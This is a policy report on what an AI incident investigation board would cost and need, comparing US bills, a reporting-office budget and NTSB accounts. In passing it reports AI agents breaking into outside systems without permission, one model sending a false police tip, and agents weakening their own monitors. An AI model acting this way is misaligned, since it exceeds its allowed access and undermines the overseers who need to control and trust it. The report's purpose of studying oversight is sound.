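# Funding, Staffing and Technical Capacity of an AI Safety Investigation Body

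## What an AI investigation body would do and what it would spend money on

An AI investigation body is a proposed public agency that would establish the causes of serious AI incidents and recommend changes, without regulating or punishing the companies involved. The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates plane crashes and other transport accidents. The idea goes back at least to 2024, when *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposed an independent board to look for the root cause of any significant AI incident.

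An AI investigation body's legal powers would do little without staff who can make sense of what it obtains and money to pay them. Discussion of such a body tends to focus on those powers instead.

The body would carry out safety investigations, which examine what caused an accident and what would prevent the next one. It would publish its findings and address recommendations to whoever could act on them, such as a company, a regulator or a legislature. It would have no power to fine anyone, withdraw a licence or decide who owes damages.

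Other public bodies investigate whether anyone broke the law. The Justice Department announced a task force in November 2026 that will coordinate its criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). A prosecutor can establish whether somebody broke a law without explaining the cause of the incident. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) points out that the main US anti-hacking statute requires specific intent to enter a computer without authorization. In many of the cases reported in 2026, no human had asked the AI system to break in anywhere, so a prosecutor might well close such a case without learning why the break-in happened.

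Keeping blame out of the inquiry also makes it easier for people to talk. Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that a candid incident report may set out what failed, when the company noticed and what its engineers knew, which would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer. Federal law bars litigants from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. Some proposals for AI would instead combine investigation with regulation. Ortega (2025) proposes in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that a government agency investigate causes and then require all relevant AI providers to adopt the improvements it identifies. Companies would then have more reason to guard what they tell the agency, but nobody could shelve its findings.

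### One investigation, from first notice to follow-up

The body would mostly investigate incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) defines the central case, a control incident, as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. (The document uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI.) A control incident need not affect anyone outside the company. A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Events in which an attacker directed the agent fall outside the definition, so investigators would sometimes have to do a fair amount of work before they knew what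 kind of case they had.

The work starts with notification. Developers are the obvious source of reports, but *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also includes users and victims. Ortega would require AI providers to report an incident within 24 hours of discovering it, but discovery can come late. One of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026; Hoefer reports that the company detected it in late September and told the police in early October. OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal of the Australian government in June. Johnson (2026) reports in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that the company learned of the breach in August, and that the prime minister said his government received word on 10 September in a general email inbox. In both cases, a 24-hour rule would have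 shortened only the time between discovery and notification.

The money for this step goes to staff who answer, sort and follow up on reports. Keeping one desk open day and night takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time employees can cover even without sick leave or holidays. The workload grows if companies must also report near-misses and internal tests.

Next, someone has to preserve the evidence before engineers restart systems, retrain models or delete logs in the ordinary course of business. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October guidance advises developers to keep the model's weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine its behaviour) and the training, evaluation and deployment environments, to the extent an investigation needs them. Investigators also need logs from the systems that received the agent's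 requests. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security firm Mitiga argues that agents have weakened their own monitors in the past, so investigators should treat an agent's account of itself as a claim and rely on the receiving system's records. He sells security services, but this is ordinary forensic caution.

Securing stored material would probably cost the body more than storing it. A leading model's weights are among the most valuable things their developer owns, and a public body that held a copy would have to protect it accordingly. The body could instead order the developer to keep the material under seal, and send its own inspectors to check. The developer would then pay most of the cost, and the body would pay for the inspections.

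Investigators may be unable to get access to evidence even when it has been preserved. Ortega says an agency would need extensive black-box access (sending the model inputs and observing what it does), some white-box access (looking at its internal workings), and the relevant documents and technical results. Investigators would also need to interview people. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that favours using existing law, told a House committee in December that the 2026 incidents trace back to human decisions about how to build the test environments, issue credentials and supervise the runs. If he is even half right, a body that examined only the model would miss much of the cause.

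Several companies may also hold the evidence. Participants in a federal workshop in May 2026 asked for clearer responsibilities across vendors and partners, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Each additional company requires another negotiation or legal demand, so at this step the body would pay for lawyers, travel, secure rooms and, where classified systems are involved, staff with clearances.

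Then comes analysis, where the AI case differs most from a crash inquiry. Investigators first build a timeline from the logs. To find the cause they then have to rerun the model in a copy of the original environment, change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour returns. Agents do not act identically on every run, so a single replay proves little. Suppose the behaviour appears in 5% of runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 64% for 20 runs and passes 95% only at 59. Testing ten conditions with that degree of confidence takes 590 runs, each of which may occupy a large model for hours. (Measuring by how much a condition raises the rate takes more still.)

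Ortega noted in 2025 that interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, could not dependably explain why a system produced a given output, and he recommended white-box access only to speed up black-box testing. An investigation body would therefore spend its analysis budget on computing power and on people who can design and interpret these tests: machine-learning researchers, software engineers and forensic analysts, plus someone who understands how organisations fail.

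Writing the report takes longer than outsiders may expect, and almost all of the cost is staff time. Lawyers and technical reviewers have to check the draft, the companies will want to correct errors and protect trade secrets, and the writers must explain the failure without showing attackers how to repeat it.

Following up on recommendations costs little in any one year but a lot over a decade. CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* recounts that the NTSB has recommended since 2008 that aircraft carry a system that shows pilots the planes around them, and that the Federal Aviation Administration has not required it. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Congress agreed on a mandate for civilian aircraft only in November 2026, with the military rules still open, so someone had to keep making the case for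 eighteen years. The Straits Times' *US Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* (2026) reports that lawmakers were trying to address 50 NTSB recommendations in one bill. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI governance think tank, recommends requiring developers to draw up plans to fix failures and having somebody check whether they carry them out.

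An investigation body would keep permanent staff largely because a panel assembled after each incident would arrive late, when logs may already be gone, and disband before anyone acted on its advice. The panel would also learn less, because only people who have worked on several cases notice recurring failures. The drawback is that the body must pay permanent staff even in months with few incidents.

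### How Washington counts money and people

A proposed agency needs two laws before it can operate. An authorization allows the agency to exist, or to receive up to a stated sum, but provides no money. An appropriation, which Congress usually passes every year, provides the money. If a law authorizes $20 million a year for a new board but Congress appropriates $12 million, the board gets $12 million. Figures in bills are mostly authorizations, though press coverage often describes them as money already provided.

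Staff numbers are in full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year, so someone who works half time for the whole year, or joins full time halfway through the year, counts as half an FTE.

There are two ways to turn these figures into a cost per person. Cost per FTE is the agency's total spending divided by its FTEs, so it includes rent, travel, contracts and equipment. Pay and benefits per FTE counts only salaries and benefits. Take an invented agency with 50 FTEs that spends $15 million a year, of which $9 million goes on pay and benefits:

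- Cost per FTE: $15 million ÷ 50 = $300,000
- Pay and benefits per FTE: $9 million ÷ 50 = $180,000

The higher figure is the right one for estimating how large a body an appropriation would support. At $300,000 per FTE, $12 million would support 40 FTEs. The lower figure is the right one to compare with industry salaries. Confusing the two produces estimates that are too high or too low, and heavy spending on computing makes the errors larger. If the invented agency rented another $5 million of computing power, its cost per FTE would rise to $400,000 without anyone getting a raise. For this reason alone, an AI investigation body could easily look extravagant beside older boards.

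### Why money and staff decide independence

If a developer says that a faulty setting caused an incident and that its engineers have corrected it, a body with its own engineers, computing power and access to the model can rerun the model with the setting corrected. If the behaviour returns, the setting was at most part of the cause. A body without these resources can only ask questions, read the logs the developer chose to hand over and publish the developer's explanation in an official report. It has to accept the developer's account, even if its members are honest and its statute calls it independent.

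An investigation body needs enough people and computing budget to test the few claims on which its conclusion rests. This takes far fewer people than a laboratory employs, but a handful of generalists with no computing budget could not do it. The body does not need to match the developer, whose engineers will always know their own system better, and duplicating their expertise at public expense would be wasteful.

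Money alone is also not enough. The outside groups that examined incidents in 2026 had skilled people, and GovAI says their limited, voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was narrow. Johnson reports that companies decide the scope, terms and time frames when they let in outside organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that evaluate and study AI systems. A well-funded agency with no right to demand access would face the same limits.

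The source of the money matters too. Anthropic drafted a bill in 2026 that would have independent evaluators work under the Commerce Department. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*, relaying a Politico report, notes that AI companies might pay the evaluators' salaries and calls this a conflict of interest. Public funding also carries a risk, since Congress can shrink an agency through the yearly appropriation without changing the law that created it.

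### Where things stood in December 2026

Over the summer of 2026, agents from several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta according to Johnson, reached outside systems without permission. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software online. Some other cases did little harm. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the State Department, which processed none of them. The Mitiga executive counts roughly 30 incidents that the four companies disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. He puts the real number above 80, but that figure is his own tally and deserves caution.

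Developers did much of the investigating themselves, and existing reporting rules did not make up for this. California officials said the Hugging Face incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified the European Union, but GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent external investigation.

The federal government had begun to build a system for handling AI incidents, mostly around reporting. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump announced in October, told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a Pentagon official in charge of designing the process. The October guidance on incidents is voluntary. Under an accord with the White House, leading AI companies had promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and a committee to oversee the companies' control teams was to meet by 31 January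 2027, according to the Czech news report *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). These auditors would monitor the controls of the companies that hired them, whereas investigators would arrive after a failure with a mandate of their own. Investigation methods were also unsettled. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), from the federal standards agency NIST, listed evidence collection and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work. A new body would therefore have to pay to develop some of its own techniques.

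No US public body was responsible for establishing why these incidents happened. Senator Ed Markey had introduced a bill in September to create one. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced another in November, which would place a board inside the federal cybersecurity agency (Infosecurity Magazine, *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*). Under both bills, others would decide fault and liability.

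## Budgets and headcounts in AI proposals and bills

Senator Markey's bill and the one from Representatives Luttrell and Torres would give their boards a fairly clear job, but it is much harder to find out what either board would cost. Most of the dollar figures that sponsors and researchers have published are for related work, such as collecting reports about dangerous AI capabilities or testing models before release. The largest staffing estimate comes from regulators in other industries.

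Ten million dollars can pay for a large team of junior civil servants or a small team of machine-learning researchers, so the rules on staff matter as well as the budget. One is pay authority, meaning legal permission to pay people outside the General Schedule, the pay scale for most US federal civilian staff. Another is whether board members draw a salary or do the work alongside an ordinary job.

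### An $8 million reporting office

A June 2024 proposal includes a line-by-line budget for a new federal office, called the coordinator, that would collect reports about dual-use capabilities, which are AI abilities that could do serious harm as well as good, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Developers would report findings from their own tests, and whistleblowers and outside researchers could also submit reports. The coordinator would check that each report was in the right category and pass it to the agency best placed to respond, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for a biological risk.

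The annual budget has four lines:

- Staff, 15 FTEs at $400,000 each: $6 million
- Technology and infrastructure, such as the first systems for receiving and sharing reports: $1.5 million
- Communications and outreach, such as meetings of the lead agencies: $300,000
- Training and workforce development: $200,000

That makes $8 million, or about $533,000 per FTE. The $400,000 is harder to interpret, because the budget does not divide it into salary, benefits and overheads. General Schedule salaries stop well short of that figure, so either it includes a good deal besides pay or the proposal assumes salaries far above the usual scale. The proposal does recommend flexible pay, along with direct-hire authority, which lets an agency skip some of the usual competitive steps. (Direct hire makes recruitment faster but does not raise anyone's salary.)

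The proposal adapts its figures for an office of 15 from the White House's fiscal 2025 budget for vulnerability management at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. That budget was a request to Congress, so the programme may have received a different amount. The coordinator would sit inside an existing department. The proposal considers the Commerce and Energy departments as well as CISA, and any of these could supply payroll, buildings and much of the legal work, which an independent agency would have to buy.

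The proposal estimates 100 to 1,000 reports a year, most of them from the five to ten companies that develop the most advanced models and test them roughly every quarter. Five companies that each reported on five capabilities four times a year would produce 100. At about 1,800 working hours per FTE, 15 people have 27,000 hours a year. Each report would get 270 hours and $80,000 if there were 100 a year, or 27 hours and $8,000 if there were 1,000. Twenty-seven hours is enough to read a report, question the company and forward the file, but not to rebuild an agent's environment and replay the run hundreds of times.

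The budget includes no money for running models. In one of the proposal's worked examples, researchers find that an AI design tool can produce workable viruses. The coordinator forwards the finding, and the lead agency confirms it in a Defense Department laboratory, so the money for this expensive step comes from another budget. The proposal separately asks Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, so that the government could evaluate models itself.

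The $8 million is therefore a useful estimate of the cost of notification, the first step in an investigation, plus a little of the follow-up. An investigation body would need a similar desk to receive reports, and the volume might be similar too. The Mitiga executive's tally of about 30 disclosed incidents in four months works out to roughly 90 a year. Staffing the desk day and night would take at least five of the 15 people. Under the proposal, this initial budget could grow if evidence emerged that AI systems had capabilities that matter to national security. The break-ins of summer 2026 would probably meet that condition.

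If the government does not set up the office, the proposal's fallback is a coordinator outside government, similar to the centre at Carnegie Mellon University that handles reports of software flaws. Such an organisation might hire more easily, since it would not need to wait for an appropriation or for every employee's security clearance, but it could only ask companies for information, not require them to provide it.

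### Staff numbers borrowed from other regulators

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine existing auditing regimes in high-risk industries, nearly all of them American, to work out whether governments should audit advanced AI themselves and how many people that would take. It finds that governments tend to do more of the auditing where a few firms dominate the market, and where the possible harm is severe or uncertain, the information is sensitive and the companies' claims are expensive to check. Advanced AI could score high on all of these factors, as nuclear cybersecurity does. The paper concludes that a public body auditing AI in the US or the EU might need hundreds of staff.

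The estimate scales each regulator's auditing staff to an American AI industry worth $25 billion a year. The aviation regulator's 1,800 FTEs become 600 to 900, and the 1,200 who work on medical devices become 100 to 200. The 40 who work on nuclear cybersecurity become 1,250 to 2,000. In securities, accounting and telecoms equipment, where private firms do most of the checking, the scaled figure stays below 30.

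Even among the three most critical sectors, the staffing estimates run from 100 to 2,000. For nuclear, if the scaling is proportional, turning 40 people into 2,000 implies a reference market of only $500 million, and the lower figure of 1,250 implies $800 million. Both are far too small to be the revenue of American nuclear power, so the reference market is presumably spending on nuclear cybersecurity alone. Scaling by the industry's whole revenue would turn the same 40 people into a much smaller number. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which market is used as the denominator, and nothing about AI determines which one is right.

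Revenue is a doubtful guide to workload, as Stein and colleagues concede. If AI revenue rose from $25 billion to $100 billion while the same half-dozen companies still built the leading models, the method would call for four times as many auditors, though the number of models to examine might hardly have changed. Stein and colleagues also call the estimate a first and simplistic one, and point out that their case studies describe how regulators are organised without measuring how well the arrangements work. Understaffing at those regulators would therefore lower the AI estimate.

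A more basic problem for an investigation body is that the number of investigators a country needs depends on how many serious incidents happen and how long each case takes, while the number of auditors depends on how many companies and products there are. American aviation has both kinds of agency, and the investigators' own accounts are much better evidence of how many investigators are needed than the regulator's headcount.

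Two of the paper's details are more reliable than its total because neither depends on the size of the industry. When a public body examines complicated products itself, technical specialists make up a large majority of the relevant staff (70% to 90% in aviation and medical devices). Testing a model or a company's security for a single threat may take up to 12 auditors. If each AI investigation needed a team of 12, a body with three open cases would need 36 technical staff, or 40 to 51 people in all. This estimate is rough because an incident inquiry may need fewer people for longer, but it suggests that the 15-person reporting office, with five people assigned to the desk, could not staff even one full team.

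Stein and colleagues suggest handling surges by keeping a pool of accredited experts from universities and companies, with contracts signed in advance so that they can start quickly. This would let a body keep fewer permanent staff, but it works only if enough experts with no tie to the company under investigation are free when an incident happens.

### The Markey bill

Senator Markey's Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act, introduced in September 2026, is the closest of the bills to an NTSB for AI. Johnson reports that the president would appoint five members for five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation, with no more than three from one party. The NTSB has the same arrangement. The board could subpoena witnesses, and its technical staff would include engineers, malware analysts and digital forensic experts.

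Neither Johnson nor the trade publication ExecutiveGov reports a budget, a staff total or a salary. The members would probably be paid, because Senate-confirmed seats with fixed terms usually carry a salary.

Johnson describes reviews of hacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would cover major cybersecurity incidents more generally, in federal civilian systems and outside government, so its staff would have to divide their time between AI cases and ordinary break-ins. The board would also examine near-misses, weaknesses that several industries share, and failures by regulators and responders.

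The board would also run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near-misses. This work is much the same as the coordinator's and, based on the 2024 figures, could cost up to $8 million a year before the board opened any cases. A voluntary system might attract fewer reports and cost less. Even so, handling reports could use most of an appropriation that looked sufficient for investigations.

The staff list also leans towards network security. An analyst who can trace an intruder through server logs can show how an agent got in, but explaining why the model tried to get in takes somebody who knows how developers train and test such models. The word "engineers" may cover these people. If Markey or a colleague revises the bill, naming machine-learning researchers would be an easy improvement. Letting the board pay them properly would also help, though it would cost more.

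### The ROOT CAUSE Act

The ROOT CAUSE Act, a November 2026 bill from Luttrell and Torres, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describe its rules in some detail, but neither gives a funding amount, headcount or pay for members.

Putting the board inside CISA would probably make it cheaper, at least on paper. It could use the agency's lawyers, secure rooms, payroll and technical staff, and much of its cost would not appear as a separate budget line. But the board might then have little money of its own. Unless the law protected its funding, CISA's leaders could move staff to more urgent work whenever the agency was short of people. After a break-in at a federal agency, the board might also have to examine CISA's advice using staff who report to CISA.

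The bill would also require the board to approve each investigation by majority vote and to publish its criteria for choosing cases. The vote would let a small board stay within its budget by declining cases it cannot staff. Outsiders might then have trouble telling whether the board opened few investigations because it lacked money or because few incidents occurred. Published criteria would help a little, since anyone could compare the incidents that met them with the investigations the board opened.

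The nearest precedent for the ROOT CAUSE board is the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was created under a 2021 executive order and whose members lost their seats in January 2025. The Department of Homeland Security's draft law, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have had outside members serve two-year terms in a personal capacity. The ROOT CAUSE board could follow that model or employ its members full time, and the choice would affect its cost more than almost anything else in the bill. A companion bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would have CISA test a programme for bringing in AI specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories.

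### The Warner bill

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, put forward the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, which would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST. The bill authorizes no sum for the board, sets no headcount and does not address members' pay.

It is much more specific about who would sit on the board. The heads of NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA), the Commerce secretary and the Treasury secretary would each choose at least one member. The Commerce secretary would add outside experts, some with ties to AI developers and some without, under conflict-of-interest rules the board would write. Members would serve terms of up to three years, renewable once. The board would have no size limit.

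Members who already work for the government would presumably keep their salaries. But an unpaid board tends to attract outside experts whose employers will cover their time, which large AI companies can afford more easily than universities can.

Meeting the timetable would also require funding. The Commerce secretary would have to establish the board within 90 days of enactment, and the board would have to hold its first meeting within 120 days. The secretary would sponsor every member for a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented intelligence, and anyone who failed to obtain one would lose the seat. These clearances often take many months and are generally unavailable to people who are not US citizens, which considerably shrinks the pool of eligible AI researchers.

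The Risk Board would develop a way of testing which AI capabilities pose serious risks and write best practices for developers, but it would not conduct investigations. The bill comes closest to investigation in a separate provision for a public database of AI incidents, drawn from public reports and voluntary submissions. When deciding whether an incident belongs in the database, NIST's director would have to identify its causal factors, including the AI system itself, how the company deployed it and how people operated it.

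Establishing causes is the most expensive part of an investigation, but the bill makes it part of entering incidents in a database and gives NIST no extra staff and no power to demand evidence for the purpose. NIST would also have to consult the developer before publishing information about a safety incident. Its staff would probably record the causes the developer had reported, perhaps with a note where the account looked doubtful. The database could still be worth having, since it would show which kinds of failure recur, but readers could not treat its entries on causes as findings.

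Elsewhere, the Warner bill sets a fine of at least $100,000 a day for a company that releases a frontier model without first giving the NSA access. The NSA would also run a secure test-bed for models before release, which other federal agencies could use if they reimbursed the NSA for the cost. This might spare an investigation body from building its own secure laboratory, but it would need money to pay the NSA.

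### What the proposals have in common

The Great American AI Act, a draft bill that two House members circulated in June 2026, would authorize $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's AI testing centre for fiscal years 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop. The centre evaluates models and writes voluntary guidance, but the draft does not make it an accident investigator.

The table sets the proposals side by side. "None reported" means that the named accounts of a bill mention no such provision.

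| Proposal | Annual sum | Headcount | Pay authority | Paid or unpaid members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting office, 2024 proposal | $8 million | 15 FTEs | Direct hire, with flexible pay | No board |
| AI auditing body, as Stein and colleagues estimate it | Estimate covers staff only | Hundreds of auditors | Not part of the estimate | No board |
| Markey bill, as Johnson and ExecutiveGov describe it | None reported | None reported beyond five members | None reported | Not reported; Senate-confirmed seats are usually salaried |
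| ROOT CAUSE Act, as Infosecurity Magazine and ExecutiveGov describe it | None reported | None reported | None reported | Not reported |
| Warner bill | None for the board | None | None | No provision for pay |

A bill that omits a funding figure can still lead to funding, because Congress can appropriate money for an agency without first authorizing an amount. Sponsors sometimes leave it out because a large number gives opponents something to attack. But a board inside an existing agency may then have to start with whatever that agency can spare. This would be worse for an AI investigation body than for most new boards, because the things it needs earliest, computing power and specialists whom companies also want, are the hardest to borrow from an agency that is short of both.

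The missing pay authority may matter more than the missing sum. Appropriators can raise a budget every year, but permission to pay above the General Schedule usually requires a change in the law. A board created without that permission could use a larger budget to hire more people at ordinary federal salaries, but might still be unable to recruit the few it most needed.

### January 2027

All of these bills will lapse unless Congress enacts them before its term ends. The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and sponsors who still want their bills will have to reintroduce them.

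Some lawmakers hope to pass other AI legislation before then. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes a proposal that would let the Homeland Security Department order companies to slow or shut down the most powerful AI systems. Companies would have to report covered incidents to the department within 15 days, so it would need staff who can assess them. The bill excludes events during structured tests and applies only to systems that companies offer to others. These limits would keep the workload small, but they would have excluded the best-known incident of the year, the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

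The November election improved the two Senate bills' chances, but neither is likely to pass. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the Democrats ahead by at least 259 to 173 in the House and by 56 to 44 in the Senate. Markey and Warner are Democrats, and their party will control the committees that decide which bills move. Luttrell's party will be in the minority, but his bill has a Democratic co-sponsor and proposes less independence from the executive branch, which may make it easier for the president to accept.

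Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a bill creating Markey's board would need at least four Republicans. The president could still veto the bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override him. If it became law, he would choose the board's five members and could leave the seats empty. He would also have to sign the board's yearly appropriation.

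Congressional committees can act sooner because they can use their subpoena power without a new law. Democrats will control that power in both chambers from January. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, while some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdictions. A committee could get logs and internal emails that no outside group obtained in 2026, but it would still need specialists to interpret them, and witnesses at its hearings would be defensive.

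Reintroduction would at least give sponsors a chance to add the missing budget and staffing figures. The Congressional Budget Office normally estimates a bill's cost once a full committee has approved it. Its analysts have to make assumptions about staff, salaries and equipment, so a board whose bill reached that stage would have an official cost estimate even if its sponsors had never proposed a budget.

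## The NTSB's accounts

None of the bills includes a budget for its board, but the NTSB, the agency Markey's board would most resemble, publishes its accounts every year. The NTSB has operated since 1967 and has investigated about 153,000 aviation accidents and incidents in the United States, so its accounts show what a mature board spends.

The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) includes the results for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025). The agency spent $143.8 million, including $98.8 million on pay and benefits, and used 421 full-time equivalents (FTEs).

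- Cost per FTE: $143.8 million ÷ 421 = about $342,000
- Pay and benefits per FTE: $98.8 million ÷ 421 = about $235,000

Pay averaged about $171,000 per FTE, and benefits added 37% to that. Of the other $107,000 per FTE, $59,000 went to contracts and $25,000 to rent. Travel was only $8,000, although investigators are on call day and night to go to crash scenes.

The reporting office proposed in 2024 would spend $400,000 per FTE on staff, which is 70% above the NTSB's pay and benefits per FTE.

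The NTSB's figures slightly understate what its investigations cost. Under the party system, companies involved in an accident lend technical staff to the fact-finding and keep paying their salaries, so the agency's budget doesn't include this labour.

### Who does the work

The table divides the fiscal 2025 total by function. "Management, IT and personnel" combines three of the NTSB's own categories.

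| Function | FTEs | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation investigations | 118 | $39.7 million |
| Railroad, pipeline and hazardous materials investigations | 45 | $15.2 million |
| Highway investigations | 33 | $11.0 million |
| Marine investigations | 22 | $6.9 million |
| Research and Engineering | 45 | $16.4 million |
| Management, IT and personnel | 116 | $41.1 million |
| Safety recommendations and communications | 32 | $10.4 million |
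| Administrative law judges | 10 | $3.1 million |

The four investigation offices have 218 FTEs, just over half the agency. Adding the engineers raises the share to 62%. The 116 people in management, IT and personnel include the staff of a round-the-clock operations centre, a division that helps victims' families, and the lawyers who issue subpoenas, so not all of them are overhead in the usual sense.

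The board itself is fairly expensive. The offices of the chairman and members had 17 positions and used 14 FTEs in fiscal 2025, which would cost about $4.8 million at the average cost per FTE. Markey's five-member board could cost about as much before hiring any investigators, if its members had similar offices.

The highway office is a better model for an AI investigation body than the aviation office. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident, but it selects which highway crashes to investigate based on their national significance, and these include crashes that involve new technology. Each multidisciplinary highway team has a lead investigator and five specialists, supported by two crash-reconstruction experts. This is fewer people than the 12 auditors that Stein and colleagues estimate are needed to test a model against a single threat.

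A standalone highway board would need more than the office's 33 FTEs and $11 million, because the office relies on the rest of the agency for laboratories, lawyers, computers and payroll. With a proportional share of everything outside the four investigation offices, it would have about 64 FTEs and cost about $22 million a year. Even this is probably too low, because a separate agency would need its own general counsel rather than a 15% share of one.

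The legal work would not shrink in proportion either. The NTSB's general counsel's office has ten FTEs, even though in most of its cases the wreckage is at the accident site rather than held by several companies.

Proposals for an AI investigation body also tend to leave out the cost of answering public records requests. The NTSB received 615 requests under the Freedom of Information Act in fiscal 2025 and reviewed more than 56,000 pages to answer such requests. It has started using commercial AI software to find personal details that it must remove. An AI body's files would also contain trade secrets and descriptions of security flaws, and its staff would have to decide line by line what the public could see.

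### Why cost per case misleads

The NTSB takes on more than 1,300 new domestic cases a year and about 450 foreign ones. Dividing $143.8 million by 1,750 gives an average of roughly $82,000 per case, but almost none of the cases cost close to that, so the average is a poor basis for an AI investigation body's budget.

Most NTSB investigations are small. In fiscal 2025 the aviation office issued 1,182 reports that only determined the probable cause and six that led to safety recommendations. The NTSB sorts aviation cases into four classes by how deeply it will investigate them, because many accidents resemble earlier ones and would teach investigators little. A single investigator often handles a regional case, typically the crash of a private or training flight, with help from specialists as needed. The aviation office has 118 full-time-equivalent staff, so it completed about ten of the probable-cause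 reports per person.

The $82,000 average is much too low for a major investigation. Across all kinds of transport, 18 investigation reports produced 127 new recommendations in fiscal 2025. Dividing the whole budget by 18 gives $8 million per report, which is far too high because the budget also paid for small cases, foreign cases and appeals heard by the agency's judges. A major investigation therefore costs between $82,000 and $8 million, and the agency's totals can't narrow that range by much.

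The foreign cases help a little because the NTSB tracks payroll and direct costs such as travel for each one. Those costs totaled $1.6 million in fiscal 2025. Two crashes, an Air India Boeing 787 at Ahmedabad and a Jeju Air Boeing 737 at Muan in South Korea, accounted for 37% of the total, at about $300,000 each. In both cases the NTSB was only assisting the country in charge of the investigation, and the Ahmedabad crash happened less than four months before the fiscal year ended. Dozens of other cases cost under $20,000 each.

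An AI investigation body could expect similarly uneven costs. At the rate that the Mitiga executive counted in 2026, it would hear of about 90 disclosed incidents a year. If it reviewed most of them briefly and investigated only a few in depth, its budget would depend almost entirely on the number of in-depth investigations. Published criteria for sorting cases, which the ROOT CAUSE Act would require, would therefore help control the budget as well as protect against favouritism.

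The length of investigations matters as much as their number. The NTSB took about 17 months to report on the door plug that blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737, two years to report on a fatal gas explosion at a Pennsylvania chocolate factory, and 27 months to report on a fatal air-ambulance crash in Nevada. At the end of fiscal 2025, it had 20 significant aviation investigations open, the oldest from September 2023.

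The average number of open cases is the number that begin each year multiplied by the years each one takes. Two major AI investigations a year, at 18 months each, would mean an average of three open cases. With teams of 12, they would need 36 technical staff, the same number derived earlier from Stein and colleagues' figure. If teams of the same size could work twice as fast and finish in nine months, the number of open cases would halve.

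Speed would probably matter more in AI than in aviation. Airliners stay in service for decades, so a recommendation that arrives after two years still applies to most of the fleet. An AI developer may have replaced a model several times by then. The NTSB can issue recommendations at any point in an investigation. It sent the Federal Aviation Administration two urgent recommendations on helicopter traffic five weeks after the January 2025 collision near Washington, long before it had determined the cause.

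### What the engineers do

The Research and Engineering office has 45 FTEs and spent $16.4 million in fiscal 2025, or about $364,000 per FTE. That is only 7% above the agency's average, even though the office runs laboratories with electron microscopes and X-ray scanners. It has four divisions and a small group of medical officers, who work on every kind of investigation.

| Part of the office | Output in fiscal 2025 | Nearest AI counterpart |
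|---|---|---|
| Vehicle Recorder | Processed 529 recording devices | Recovering logs and putting them on one timeline |
| Vehicle Performance | Produced 61 studies and animations | Rerunning a model in a copy of its environment |
| Materials Laboratory | Examined parts and wreckage from 141 accidents | Examining a model's internal workings |
| Safety Research | Answered 216 requests for data and statistics | Finding patterns across incidents |
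| Medical officers | Produced more than 226 reports | None |

The recorder division's work is the closest match to an AI investigator's. Its engineers extract data from flight recorders, ships, trains and phones, convert raw binary files into usable measurements, and synchronise the clocks of different devices. They also search unstructured files for undocumented data. An AI investigator with logs from a developer, a cloud provider and a breached company would do much the same work with different file formats.

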